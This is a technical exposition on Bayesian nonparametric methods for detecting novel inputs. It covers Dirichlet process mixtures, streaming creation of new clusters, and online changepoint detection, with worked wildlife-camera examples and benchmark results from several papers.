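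Lee and Kang's CIFAR-100 results resemble those of Linderman and colleagues. On near images, a detector using softmax probabilities had the highest average score over six networks, 78.94, compared with 76.54 for VarRatio. On far images, VarRatio had the highest average, 82.84. Distances between features seem to be less useful when the novel images closely resemble the known classes and the network's features are only moderately good.

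Some high scores in this field come from detectors fitted partly on novel images, and Lee and Kang show that such scores can be misleading. They fitted a linear rule to whitened features using half of a novel collection and tested it on the other half, which gave an average AUROC of 98.91 on ImageNet and 94.51 on CIFAR-100. When they instead fitted the rule on novel collections other than the one used for testing, the averages fell to 91.65 and 74.70. The CIFAR-100 average was then well below the 80.84 that VarRatio reached without any fitting. The rule had largely learned to recognise particular collections. A base distribution estimated from the known classes avoids this problem.

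Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from 655 photographs in ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled "electric ray". At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best detector on EVA02-L missed 65.0% of these photographs, compared with 16.9% of the NINCO images. Mahalanobis++ or its relative version had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight networks, which gives some support to the family of detectors that includes the mixtures.

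A different approach did better on this test. Vision-language models measure how well an image matches a written name, so a detector can compare the known class names with a list of names for things outside those classes. Its score is

(total match with known names) / (total match with known names + total match with outside names)

This has the same form as the probability of a known cause, with the outside names in place of the new-cause predictive. Averaged over eight models, the miss rate was 74.6% with names from a general dictionary, 58.6% with names that a language model generated as close relatives of each known class, and 13.8% with the correct names of the novel objects, which no deployed detector would have. So for difficult cases, a base distribution concentrated near the known classes may work better than a broad one.

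### Outliers in fixed data sets

Some applications have no labelled classes and look for anomalies within a single collection. According to Linderman and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2024) fitted an ensemble of Dirichlet process mixtures of normal distributions to random projections of the data. Each mixture used only a subset of the inputs. Projection avoids estimating large covariance matrices, and the ensemble makes the result less dependent on any one projection.

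The inputs can also be whole curves. *Bayesian Nonparametric Detection of Anomalies in Multivariate Functional Data* (Krasnov and Stephens) uses a mixture whose causes are Gaussian processes, or normal distributions over curves. The model groups the curves and treats small groups as anomalies. In each experiment, about 15% of the curves were anomalous, and the model received labels for 15% of the normal ones.

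They tested it on three real data sets, each resampled to 32 points per curve. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Normal curves | Anomalies | Anomalies found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen movements for the letter "a" | Letter "b" | 30 of 30 | 0 of 170 | 1.00 |
| Vibrations on good asphalt | Damaged asphalt | 129 of 134 | 74 of 759 | 0.77 |
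| Weekday pedestrian counts | Weekend counts | 44 of 45 | 6 of 255 | 0.93 |

The better of two competing methods scored 0.61, 0.83 and 0.48, so the mixture did worse on the asphalt data. Both competing methods also had the advantage of a cut-off chosen using the true labels. Krasnov and Stephens attribute the false alarms on asphalt to curves that are less smooth than the model assumes.

In their simulations, with 300 curves in each data set, the median F1 over 100 repetitions was between 0.90 and 1.00. They report medians because the model occasionally put every curve into one group, which can happen when a cause is flexible enough to increase its variance and absorb the anomalies. Each analysis took four runs of 55,000 steps, because a single run could get stuck in a poor grouping. The method is better suited to studying a finished data set than to scoring 30,000 images a day.

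### Choosing a covariance structure

The best mixture on near images changed with the number of training images per class relative to the number of features:

| Collection | Images per class | Features | Images per class / features | Best mixture on near images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 1.0 | Shared |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1,280 | 768 | 1.7 | Coupled diagonal |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 9.8 | Full |

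This suggests a rough rule:

- If the ratio is about 1 or less, or if the classes have similar covariances, use the shared structure.
- If the ratio is between about 1 and 10 and the variances clearly differ between classes, rotate the features and use a diagonal structure. Choose the coupled version if a class with a large variance in one feature tends to have large variances in the others.
- If the ratio is about 10 or more and the correlations also differ between classes, try the full structure.

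The cut-offs are uncertain because they come from only three collections. Keeping 128 ImageNet features raises the ratio to 10, but the full mixture still did worse than the diagonal mixtures. The kind of novelty also matters, since the shared mixture did better than both diagonal ones on far images in all three collections.

A designer should therefore fit the shared structure first and replace it only if another one both assigns a higher density to held-out images of the known classes and better detects classes removed from training. For the camera with 1,000 images each of badgers and foxes and 768 features, the ratio of images per class to features is 1.3. The shared structure is still the safer choice, because two species are too few to estimate how much covariances vary between species.

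## Turning flagged inputs into new causes on a stream

Once a detector has flagged the first photograph of a musky rat-kangaroo, the running model should create a cause that later photographs of the animal can join. This step, called a birth, is difficult because the program has to decide on it before seeing the images that would show whether a new cause is needed.

### Why the program has to approximate

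An exact method would calculate the posterior probability of every possible grouping of the inputs. This is easy for two images. Suppose the model has the badger cause with 1,000 images centred on 0, and α = 1, and images arrive at x = 4.2 and x = 5.2. There are five possible groupings:

| Image at 4.2 | Image at 5.2 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| New cause | The same new cause | 69.9% |
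| Badger | New cause | 18.4% |
| New cause | A different new cause | 11.3% |
| Badger | Badger | 0.3% |
| New cause | Badger | 0.2% |

There are 115,975 ways to group ten images and about 52 trillion ways to group twenty. Alejandre, Larrañaga and Bielza (2026) point out in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* that this count, called the Bell number, grows faster than exponentially. The density of any single grouping is simple to calculate, but no program can sum the densities of all possible groupings of a day's images.

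### The one-pass update

The cheapest approximation keeps a single grouping and never revisits it. For each cause, the program stores the count n_k, the mean x̄_k and the scatter S_k. When an input x arrives, it does the following:

1. Score: calculate n_k p(x | cause k) for every existing cause, and α p(x | new) for a new one.
2. Assign or create: if α p(x | new) is the largest product, create a cause. Otherwise assign x to the cause with the largest product.
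3. Update: for a new cause, set the count to 1, the mean to x and the scatter to 0. For an existing cause, use the formulas below.
4. Recalculate the predictive distribution of that one cause, and discard x.

The update for an existing cause is

n_new = n_old + 1

x̄_new = x̄_old + (x − x̄_old) / n_new

S_new = S_old + (x − x̄_old)(x − x̄_new)ᵀ

These formulas give exactly the mean and scatter that the program would get from all the stored images.

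Suppose four images now reach the badger model, at 6.0, 0.5, 5.5 and 6.5. The table shows the product for each cause, using the known within-cause standard deviation of 1 and the base distribution with standard deviation 10.

| x | Badger | Cause 2 | New cause | Decision | Cause 2 afterwards (count, mean, scatter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.0000062 | – | 0.0332 | Create cause 2 | 1, 6.00, 0 |
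| 0.5 | 352 | 0.00017 | 0.0396 | Badger | 1, 6.00, 0 |
| 5.5 | 0.00011 | 0.269 | 0.0342 | Cause 2 | 2, 5.75, 0.125 |
| 6.5 | 0.00000027 | 0.533 | 0.0322 | Cause 2 | 3, 6.00, 0.5 |

The image at 5.5 joins cause 2 with a probability of 88.7%. Cause 2 has only one image, so its prior weight is the same as that of a new cause. But it predicts another image near 6, while a new cause could lie anywhere over a much wider range. By the image at 6.5, cause 2 has twice the prior weight and a better-known centre, and the probability rises to 94.3%. (The scatter plays no part in these scores because the spread is known. It matters when the program has to learn the spread too.)

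The weakness of this method is that its grouping can depend on the order in which images arrive. If the image at 4.2 arrives before the one at 5.2, it joins the badgers, with a probability of 62%. The image at 5.2 then starts its own cause, and the resulting grouping has a posterior probability of only 18.4%. If 5.2 arrives first, it starts a new cause and 4.2 joins it, which is the best grouping. The Dirichlet process mixture is exchangeable, so it gives the same posterior in both cases. The order matters only because the program fixes each assignment before the next image arrives.

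Alejandre and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to run the data through in several orders and keep the best result. Even ten images have 3.6 million possible orders, so a program can try only a few of them. It also has to store the images, which a pure one-pass program doesn't need to do.

### Procedures that can correct a mistake

Other procedures reduce this dependence on order by storing more or calculating more. In the table, K is the number of causes.

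| Procedure | What it stores | Density calculations per input | Can it undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | Every input and its current group | About K in each of many sweeps | Yes |
| Batch variational inference | Every input, with a probability for each cause | About K in each of several passes | Yes |
| One-pass assignment | Count, mean and scatter of each cause | K + 1, once | No |
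| Sequential variational updates | The same, with fractional counts | K + 1, once | No, but it commits less to each decision |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with m groupings | m groupings and the statistics of their causes | Up to m(K + 1) | Yes, if a better grouping is among the m |

Exchangeability allows the program to reassign images repeatedly, and Gibbs sampling does this by drawing each image's new cause at random according to its posterior probabilities. In the example, the program would remove the image at 4.2 from the badgers and move it to the cause of 5.2 with a probability of 70%. Over many sweeps through all the images, this produces groupings in proportion to their posterior probabilities. For 30,000 images and 175 causes, 1,000 sweeps require about 5 billion density calculations, compared with 5 million for one pass. Scoring a new input is also slower, because the program should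 average the score over many sampled groupings.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to be as close to the posterior as possible. Each image gets a probability for each cause, such as 70% for one and 30% for another, and the program alternates between updating these probabilities and updating the causes. This is usually faster than Gibbs sampling but less accurate, because it treats the assignments of different images as independent. A common version for large data sets requires the total number of inputs in advance, which is awkward for a stream with no end. Alejandre and colleagues instead use a "memoized" version, which processes the data in batches, saves a summary of each, and can add or remove causes as it goes.

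*Online Learning of Nonparametric Mixture Models via Sequential Variational Approximation* (Lin, 2013), which *Streaming Variational Inference for Bayesian Nonparametric Mixture Models* (2014) cites as earlier work, applies the variational idea in a single pass. The program splits an ambiguous image between causes instead of choosing one. In a simple version of the update, the image at 4.2 adds 0.62 to the badgers' count and 0.38 to a new cause's count. When the image at 5.2 arrives, the new cause is already nearby and receives about two-thirds of it. The program still can't reverse its first decision, but that decision does less damage.

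Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps several complete groupings, called particles, and gives each a weight. When an image arrives, the program extends each particle once for every existing cause the image could join and once for a new cause. It multiplies the weights by the corresponding probabilities and keeps the m particles with the highest weights. With m = 2, the program would keep both "badger" and "new cause" for the image at 4.2. After the image at 5.2, the particle that puts both images under the same new cause has a weight of 79%, so the program corrects its first guess. One-pass assignment is the special case m = 1.

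SMC has trouble when many groupings are uncertain, because the number of plausible combinations multiplies. Ten separate pairs of images, each with two plausible groupings, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plausible combinations. If the program keeps only 100 particles, it soon discards the alternatives for older images, and every surviving particle groups those images the same way.

Trojan, Myshkov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Monte Carlo*, address this by splitting the problem. If two sets of images never share a cause in any surviving particle, the program stores particles for each set separately. Two particles for each of the ten pairs then represent all 1,024 combinations. When a new image might belong to more than one set, the program rejoins those sets. Trojan and colleagues prove that a split never makes the approximation worse, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler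 divergence from it to the true posterior.

The comparison used simulated and real data, with the order shuffled for each repetition and 100 particles for both versions of SMC. The simulated data set had 700 points from 80 normal clusters. The two real data sets, drawn from Wikipedia (REBEL-200) and Twitter (TweetNERD), each contained text fragments referring to 200 entities. The F1 score here measures how well a method groups items that belong together and separates those that don't.

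| Method | Normal clusters, F1 | Normal clusters, minutes | REBEL-200, F1 | TweetNERD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 0.78 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| SMC | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Split SMC | 0.88 | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gibbs sampling | 0.88 | 54.4 | – | – |
| Repeated merging | 0.87 | 239.9 | – | – |

On the normal clusters, split SMC matched Gibbs sampling in about a thirtieth of the time. Its results varied much less with the order of the data, and its lead over the other one-pass methods grew as more points arrived. On the text data, it beat one-pass assignment by only one point on REBEL-200 and four on TweetNERD, where ordinary SMC did slightly better than split SMC. Gibbs sampling and repeated merging gave no meaningful results there within the time limit of about 2.8 hours. None of these data sets had more than 2,000 items, so the results are weak evidence of how split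 SMC would perform on a stream of 30,000 images a day.

A deployed system can raise an alarm immediately after a single pass, then use Gibbs sampling overnight to regroup the flagged images while the known causes stay fixed. For 100 flagged images, 1,000 sweeps take only 100,000 reassignments. Because the overnight run only regroups flagged images, it can't correct an image that the first pass wrongly grouped with the badgers, so the program should also store images that came close to being flagged.

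### DP-BOA on ten image collections

The best test of one-pass assignment on network features is DP-BOA, in which Gu and colleagues apply it to on-the-fly category discovery. The system starts with labelled images of some categories and must then assign each unlabelled image to a category as soon as it arrives.

Gu and colleagues take features from a ViT-B/16 network pretrained on unlabelled images. They train its last block to classify the labelled images, then freeze the network. They model each known category as a normal distribution with its own full covariance matrix and estimate the base distribution from the known categories, much as in the previous section. During the stream, they update each category's count, mean and scatter.

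The ten collections cover everyday images (CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100), birds (CUB), car models, cats and dogs (OxfordPets), pressed plants (Herbarium19), and four groups from iNaturalist, a site for recording nature sightings. About half the categories in each collection are known, except in CIFAR-100, where 80 of 100 are. Half the images of the known categories are labelled examples, and the stream contains the other half plus all the images of new categories.

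The table compares DP-BOA with PHE, the strongest earlier method that uses only the labelled images and the same type of network. PHE turns each image into a short binary code and assigns the image to a category if that code is similar enough to the category's. The figures are percentages of images assigned to the right category.

| Collection | DP-BOA overall | DP-BOA known | DP-BOA new | PHE overall | PHE known | PHE new |
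|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animalia | 50.7 | 67.6 | 43.7 | 40.3 | 55.7 | 31.8 |
| Arachnida | 50.6 | 53.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 75.7 | 12.6 |
| Fungi | 51.8 | 65.0 | 46.0 | 31.4 | 67.9 | 15.2 |
| Mollusca | 48.9 | 53.9 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 65.0 | 26.5 |
| CUB | 53.4 | 57.2 | 51.6 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 27.0 |
| Stanford Cars | 32.4 | 58.8 | 19.7 | 31.3 | 61.9 | 16.8 |
| OxfordPets | 59.0 | 63.6 | 56.6 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
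| Herbarium19 | 30.2 | 46.4 | 21.5 | 22.6 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 57.4 | 72.1 | 27.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 33.8 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 34.0 | 80.2 | 10.9 |

DP-BOA is more accurate than PHE on new categories in all ten collections, often by a wide margin. But PHE is more accurate on known categories in five of them, by as much as 22 points on Arachnida. If DP-BOA sorted photographs from a wildlife camera, many known spiders would end up in the wrong group.

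Two other recent methods draw on outside knowledge. DiffGRE trains on synthetic images of imagined new categories, and Sync uses text, a few queries to a human labeller, and CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. When the comparison includes these methods, DP-BOA has the best overall accuracy on eight of the ten collections. Sync leads on the other two, with 61.6% on OxfordPets and 44.0% against 33.8% on ImageNet-100.

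The result on ImageNet-100 seems to depend mostly on the features. Gu and colleagues kept the same rule for assigning images but trained the network with an additional objective that pulls images of the same class together. DP-BOA's overall accuracy rose from 33.8% to 47.1%, and its accuracy on new categories rose from 12.7% to 28.2%, compared with 22.8% for Sync.

DP-BOA also comes fairly close to the true number of categories. On CUB, which has 200, it ends with 175, while PHE ends with 318 and SMILE, an older method that also uses binary codes, ends with 924. On Stanford Cars, which has 196, DP-BOA ends with 177. But a close count doesn't guarantee accurate groups, since DP-BOA puts only 19.7% of the Stanford Cars images from new categories in the right one.

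Updating the categories during the stream is essential for accuracy on new ones. When Gu and colleagues froze the updates, accuracy on new categories fell from 51.6% to 27.0% on CUB and from 43.7% to 30.5% on Animalia, while accuracy on known categories fell by only about four points on both datasets. New categories depend more on updates because each starts from a single image, whereas a known category starts with a reasonable estimate of its centre and spread.

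They also tested the effect of arrival order by sending images of the same category in bursts of up to ten. Overall accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.5% on CUB, barely changed on OxfordPets, and rose from 32.4% to 35.0% on Stanford Cars. This is reassuring for short visits by one animal, but the test doesn't cover a camera that sees only badgers for three months, or two similar new species that arrive a season apart.

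The computation is manageable. On CUB, each image takes an average of 59 milliseconds on a graphics card, so 30,000 images would take about half an hour. Each category needs about 3.7 megabytes for its covariance matrix. A lighter version keeps only 32 directions of each covariance matrix and an average variance for the rest. It cuts memory on CUB from 619 to 51 megabytes but lowers overall accuracy by 1.2 points.

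### When a new cause should count as known

A plain one-pass program stops treating a source as new almost immediately. In the worked example, the image at 5.5 has only an 11% probability of coming from a cause not yet in the model, because cause 2 already exists. A program that raises alarms based on that probability would flag the first rat-kangaroo but not the second.

The remedy is a holding period, during which a new cause can collect images but remains provisional. The program then raises an alarm according to the probability that the image belongs to no approved cause:

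P(not approved | x) = (products for provisional causes + α p(x | new)) / sum of all products

For the image at 5.5, this is 99.96%. The reviewer can see that the image is unfamiliar but resembles an earlier one. However, alarms continue until someone or something approves the cause, so the program should gather them into one report per group.

Approval commonly requires a minimum number of images. This prevents a single balloon from becoming a known cause, but it delays the recognition of rare species. If one image in 1,000 shows a rat-kangaroo, collecting thirty takes about 30,000 images. A busy online service receives that many in a day, but a camera that takes ten pictures a day needs eight years. The program should also count visits rather than frames, since a balloon caught in a branch can easily produce thirty photographs.

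Pisante and Formentin (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space*, use stricter promotion rules in a system that sorts requests to a chatbot by what the user wants, known as the intent. A request is a candidate for a new intent only if it meets three conditions:

- The classifier has low confidence in every known intent.
- The network that encodes the request is uncertain about where to place it.
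- The request has a low density under a Dirichlet process mixture fitted to the known intents.

The system leaves a request unassigned if the evidence is inconclusive. A second mixture groups the candidates, and a group becomes a new intent if it has enough members, a high enough average density and a low enough average uncertainty. Every candidate has already exceeded one limit on uncertainty, so the limit on a group's average uncertainty has to be higher, or no group could pass.

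The experiment began with 50 known intents and added two batches of 50 new ones. Over five runs, 84% to 88% of the requests that the system flagged as new really were new, but it found only 51% to 57% of all the new requests. Forcing it to assign the ambiguous requests lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.8% and the F1 score for detecting new requests from 0.69 to 0.56.

The promoted groups varied widely in quality. In the best ones, 91% to 97% of the requests shared one intent, compared with 19% to 60% in the mixed ones. Overall agreement with the true intents was close to chance. Pisante and Formentin attribute this mainly to their cautious design, which leaves many requests ungrouped. But caution can't explain why groups with purity as low as 19% passed the test. A group can be large and dense and still contain several intents that the features don't separate.

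### Merging, pruning and human labelling

A one-pass program may split one species into two causes, particularly if its first two images look different. Merging repairs this. From the prior probability of a grouping, the odds in favor of one cause over two are

(n_a + n_b − 1)! / [α (n_a − 1)! (n_b − 1)!] × Bayes factor

where the Bayes factor is the density of all the images under one shared cause, divided by their density under two separate causes. The program doesn't need the original images to merge them. It adds the counts, takes the weighted average of the means, and calculates the combined scatter as

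S = S_a + S_b + [n_a n_b / (n_a + n_b)] (x̄_a − x̄_b)(x̄_a − x̄_b)ᵀ

Merging can also erase a real species. Suppose two causes have ten images each, with means of 7 and 9 and a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the means is about 4.5 times its standard error, and the Bayes factor is about 700 to 1 against merging. But the prior favors merging by 923,780 to 1 when α = 1, so the posterior odds still favor merging by about 1,300 to 1. With ten images each, the means have to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart before the odds favor two causes. The program should therefore save the separate statistics, because it can't recover them from the combined ones.

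Checking every pair also takes time, since 175 causes form 15,225 pairs. And merging only joins whole causes, so it can't correct the error if the program counted a rat-kangaroo as a badger.

Pruning deletes causes that have stopped growing, including the balloon and the small surplus causes that these mixtures tend to produce. On Animalia, DP-BOA's rate of creating new categories for animals that had already appeared fell to 0.5% of images by the end of the stream, against 4.4% for PHE. At 30,000 images a day, even 0.5% would add 150 unnecessary causes, taking up about half a gigabyte. But pruning can also delete causes for rare species. If the program deletes a cause after six months without a new image, an animal that passes once a year triggers a new alarm every time and never accumulates enough images for approval.

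Human labelling is the most reliable safeguard but also the slowest. Grouping makes it faster because one decision can cover thirty images, but only if the group is pure. Looking at ten randomly chosen images is a good check. If only 60% of a large group belongs to one species, there is less than a 1% chance that all ten images show that species. The chance rises to 60% if 95% of the group belongs to it. A mixed group should go back for regrouping, because approving it under one name would carry the program's mistake into the training labels.

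### How mistakes spread

An early mistake changes the scores of later images. Suppose the program has grouped the 1,000 badgers with 100 images of a new species, centred on x = 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If it also re-estimates the spread, the badger cause now has a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 1.32. Its upper boundary moves from 4.3 to about 5.9. An image at 5.5, which would almost certainly have started a new cause before, now counts as a badger and widens the cause a little more.

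Freezing the approved causes while provisional causes continue to learn prevents this, but the detector then can't follow harmless changes, such as the badgers' winter coats. A compromise is to learn only from images that clearly belong to a cause, but this underestimates how much the images vary. If the program learns only from badgers within two standard deviations of the centre, their variance is 0.77 instead of 1. The badger cause gradually narrows, and ordinary badgers begin to raise false alarms. It is safer to update approved causes from a random sample that a person has checked.

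Repetition can also make an unwanted input familiar. Suppose a fogged lens produces images near x = 6. After ten of them, the probability that the next one comes from a new cause is only 0.9%. The program has correctly learned that such images are common, but the camera still needs cleaning. Anyone able to send many similar inputs to an online service could use the same effect to stop the service from flagging them.

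Automatic promotion makes this harder to reverse. In Pisante and Formentin's system, a promoted intent becomes an ordinary known class and helps train later versions of the classifier. The system also keeps a store of 5,000 past examples for retraining, 95% chosen because the network was uncertain about them. This helps preserve difficult cases, but could also preserve the doubtful members of a badly formed group.

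A program can label each cause as approved, provisional or unwanted, so that it doesn't treat a cause as acceptable just because it is common. The fogged-lens images then form one group that continues to raise an alarm. Patches of moving grass that the animal detector mistakes for wildlife can form another group, which the reviewer marks as harmless once and doesn't have to see again.

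## Detecting a regime change in a stream

Suppose someone replaces the camera's lens, and the average for badger images shifts from 0 to 1 while the standard deviation stays the same. No single image is enough to reveal the change, because about one in six of the old badger images was already above 1. The program has to combine evidence from successive images, and how quickly it can do so depends on its prior.

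### Why the Chinese restaurant process is the wrong prior for time

Compare two explanations of the latest m images. Either they all belong to the badger cause, which already has n images, or they all belong to one new cause. Under the Chinese restaurant process (CRP), the new cause contributes the factors α, 1, 2, …, m − 1, and the badger cause would contribute n, n + 1, …, n + m − 1. The denominators are the same for both, so the prior odds of the new cause are

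α (m − 1)! / [n (n + 1) … (n + m − 1)]

With α = 1 and n = 1,000, the prior odds of a new regime are 1 to 1,000 for one image, about 1 to a million for two and about 2 to a billion for three. After the first, the mth image multiplies the odds by (m − 1)/(n + m − 1), so each one lowers them further. This happens because the prior is exchangeable and so doesn't account for neighbouring images tending to come from the same regime.

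The hazard rate h is the prior probability that the current regime ends at any given step. A new regime has the same probability of continuing at each step as the old one, so the prior odds of a change at a given image are h/(1 − h), however many images follow. With h = 1/1,000, the odds are 1 to 999.

The two priors are easy to compare with the evidence on a log scale, where one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in the odds. An image at x is e^(x − 1/2) times as probable under a mean of 1 as under a mean of 0, so it adds x − 1/2 nats of evidence for the change. If the mean is 1, the evidence averages 0.5 nats per image.

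| Images since the change | Average evidence (nats) | CRP penalty | Hazard penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 14 | 7 | 74 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 336 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1,388 | 6.9 |

With the hazard rate, about 14 images are enough, or a day and a half of pictures from a camera that takes ten a day. With the CRP, the evidence overtakes the penalty only after about 5,600 images, or 18 months. That figure assumes that the centre of the badger cause stays fixed at 0. If the model updates the centre using the images assigned to that cause, the centre moves towards 1 and the evidence never overtakes the penalty. Raising α doesn't help much, since α appears only once in the odds. With α = 1,000, the penalty for 14 images is still 67 nats.

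The CRP does better with large shifts. A shift of d standard deviations provides an average of d²/2 nats of evidence per image. When d = 4, this is 8 nats, which exceeds the first penalty of 6.9. That is why three images at x = 4 were enough to establish a new group in the earlier example.

### The cost of not knowing the new mean

The figure of 14 images assumes that the program knows where the new mean will be. Usually it has only the base distribution, which gives the new mean a variance of s² around 0. Averaging over the possible means changes the evidence from m images with average x̄ to

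m² s² x̄² / [2(1 + m s²)] − ½ ln(1 + m s²)

The first term is close to m x̄²/2, the evidence for the best-fitting mean. The second is the penalty for spreading the prior over many other means. With s = 10 and an average of exactly 1, the penalty is about 3.8 nats and the program needs 22 images instead of 14. With s = 1, it needs 18.

The penalty for not knowing the new means is much larger when there are many features. Suppose the network has 768 independent features, the new mean of each is unknown with s = 1, and only one feature has shifted. The other 767 supply no evidence for a change but still add to the penalty, so the program needs about 5,900 images to detect the shift. It is better to monitor a few directions in which a change is likely, such as overall brightness or the scores of the known classes, than to allow for a change in every feature.

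### Bayesian online changepoint detection

The time of the last change is unknown, so the program has to consider every possible starting point of the current regime. Adams and MacKay (2007) gave an exact way to do this in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*. They define the run length r as the number of inputs since the last change. At each step, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero.

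The hazard may depend on the age of the regime. If P(g) is the prior probability that a regime lasts g steps, the hazard at age τ is

H(τ) = P(τ) / [P(τ) + P(τ + 1) + …]

A geometric distribution of durations with mean λ gives a constant hazard of 1/λ. Modeling a camera whose battery always fails after about three months would require a hazard that rises with the battery's age.

For every run length, the program stores a probability and the count and mean of the inputs in that run. When x arrives, it does the following:

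1. Calculate the predictive density of x for each run length r, using only the last r inputs and the base distribution.
2. Multiply each run length's probability by its predictive density.
3. Move a share 1 − H of each product to run length r + 1.
4. Add together the remaining shares, H times each product, and assign the sum to run length 0.
5. Divide everything by the total, and update the counts and means.

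Suppose the new lens shifts the badger images by 3 instead of 1, and the first three are at 3.0, 2.5 and 3.5. With s = 10, a constant hazard of 1/1,000 and no earlier change, the probabilities after each image are:

| Image | No change | Changed just before the first image | Changed between these images | Run length 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 99.1% | 0.8% | – | 0.1% |
| 2.5 | 88.3% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
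| 3.5 | 2.5% | 96.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

After three images, the odds are about 39 to 1 that the lens change began a new regime. Under the CRP, with the same three densities, the odds are about 13,000 to 1 against assigning the images to a new cause.

An alarm should use the probability that the current run is short, for example that it began within the last 50 images, rather than the last column. Step 4 gives run length 0 a share H of the total, so with a constant hazard its probability always equals the hazard, whatever the data. A run length of 0 after the third image means only that the fourth might start a new regime.

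The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, so the time and memory needed per step also grow. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths when their combined probability is below a threshold such as 1/10,000. The average time and memory per input then stay roughly proportional to the expected run length.

"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" demonstrates the method on measurements from the drilling of a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975 and the dates of British coal mine disasters. Only the predictive distribution differs between the three cases, to detect changes in the mean of the well measurements, the variance of the returns and the rate of the disasters. On the well data, the run length, which is the time since the last change, fell to zero at visible jumps. The paper doesn't count false alarms or compare the method with other detectors.

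*BLAST* (Zheng and Mak, 2025) extends the run-length calculation to whole images. It first fits a model of how neighbouring pixels vary together, using reference images from before any change, and then uses that model to monitor the stream. In a test on 35 images of a street, with a car appearing in the sixteenth, two standard detectors that ignored image structure reacted slowly. The output of a third, based on neural networks, began to rise before the car appeared, which risks a false alarm. One street scene is weak evidence, but it illustrates why the predictive distribution matters as much as the prior on changes.

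### Outliers and gradual drift

A single odd picture can make the run-length calculation report a false regime change. If a balloon produces an image at x = 8, that image has almost no probability under the badger regime, so the program infers that the regime has changed. The next ordinary badger then looks like a second change, and the program has to relearn what badgers look like. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) shows this on a simulated regression problem with occasional extreme values, where a standard run-length filter splits the data into too many segments. It develops a filter that gives outliers less weight.

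Another remedy is to use a Dirichlet process mixture within each regime. With α = 1 and 1,000 badger images, the mixture gives a new cause a weight of about 1/1,000, the same as the hazard. After the balloon, "one odd image" and "a new regime" are therefore about equally probable. With s = 10, one ordinary badger image raises the probability of the old regime to about 95%, and a second raises it to about 99%. A lasting change produces a series of odd images, and the mixture explanation incurs a penalty for each one, so a regime change soon becomes the more probable explanation.

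Gradual drift causes a different problem, because Adams and MacKay assume that the parameters before and after a change are independent, so each new regime starts from the base distribution. If the badgers' coats thicken over two months, the program either misses the drift or splits it into a series of artificial regimes and estimates the parameters from scratch in each one.

Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, organise the alternatives in a framework called BONE. A designer chooses a model for the observations, a variable that tracks how the process changes, and a rule for how much the model retains when it does. Two further choices concern the approximations. The tracking variable determines which kinds of change the program can represent:

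| Tracking variable | Suitable for | Possible values as inputs arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Run length | Regimes that don't return, known hazard | One more at each step |
| Run length and number of changes so far | Regimes that don't return, unknown hazard | Grows faster than for run length alone |
| A yes or no for every past input, saying whether it belongs to the current regime | Regimes that return | Doubles at each step |
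| One of K fixed models | A known set of alternatives | Constant |

Duran-Martin and colleagues also propose a compromise between a full reset and no reset. Let ν be the probability that the current regime continues. If ν falls to a chosen limit or below, the program resets to the base distribution. Otherwise it blends the two:

new mean = ν × current mean + (1 − ν) × base mean

new variance = ν² × current variance + (1 − ν²) × base variance

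These are the mean and variance of the program's distribution over the model's parameters, such as the badger centre. With a limit of 0.5, the program resets only when a change is at least as likely as not. The blend allows slow drift, but how much past data it retains depends strongly on the base distribution. After 1,000 badger images, the variance of the centre is 0.001. If ν = 0.999 and the base variance is 100, one blend raises the variance to 0.2, as if the program had seen only five images. The designer should therefore choose a base distribution no wider than the plausible changes.

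For robot control, *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) weakens old evidence without discarding it. A network that represents the robot's state is trained offline and then frozen, and only a final linear layer learns during operation. When a change seems likely, the program multiplies the precision of that layer's estimates (the inverse of their variance) by β², where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a thousand past images would count as ten. The program keeps several possible histories of changes at once, so it doesn't have to classify a deviation immediately as noise or a real shift.

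Yadav and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor that flies a figure of eight with a swinging load and drops it halfway. They report that the method predicted better, recovered faster and tracked the path more closely than the alternatives they tested. Keeping some old evidence makes sense there because the aircraft itself stays the same after the drop. It would be less useful for a camera moved to another wood, where the old average could distort the program's results for the first few dozen images.

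### False alarms and delay

For the shift from 0 to 1, a CUSUM chart makes the trade-off between false alarms and delay easy to calculate. It adds x − 1/2 for each image, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit. A standard approximation gives:

| Limit | Average images between false alarms | Average delay in images |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 nats (1,000 to 1) | 6,400 | 14 |
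| 9.2 nats (10,000 to 1) | 64,000 | 19 |
| 13.8 nats (1,000,000 to 1) | 6.4 million | 28 |

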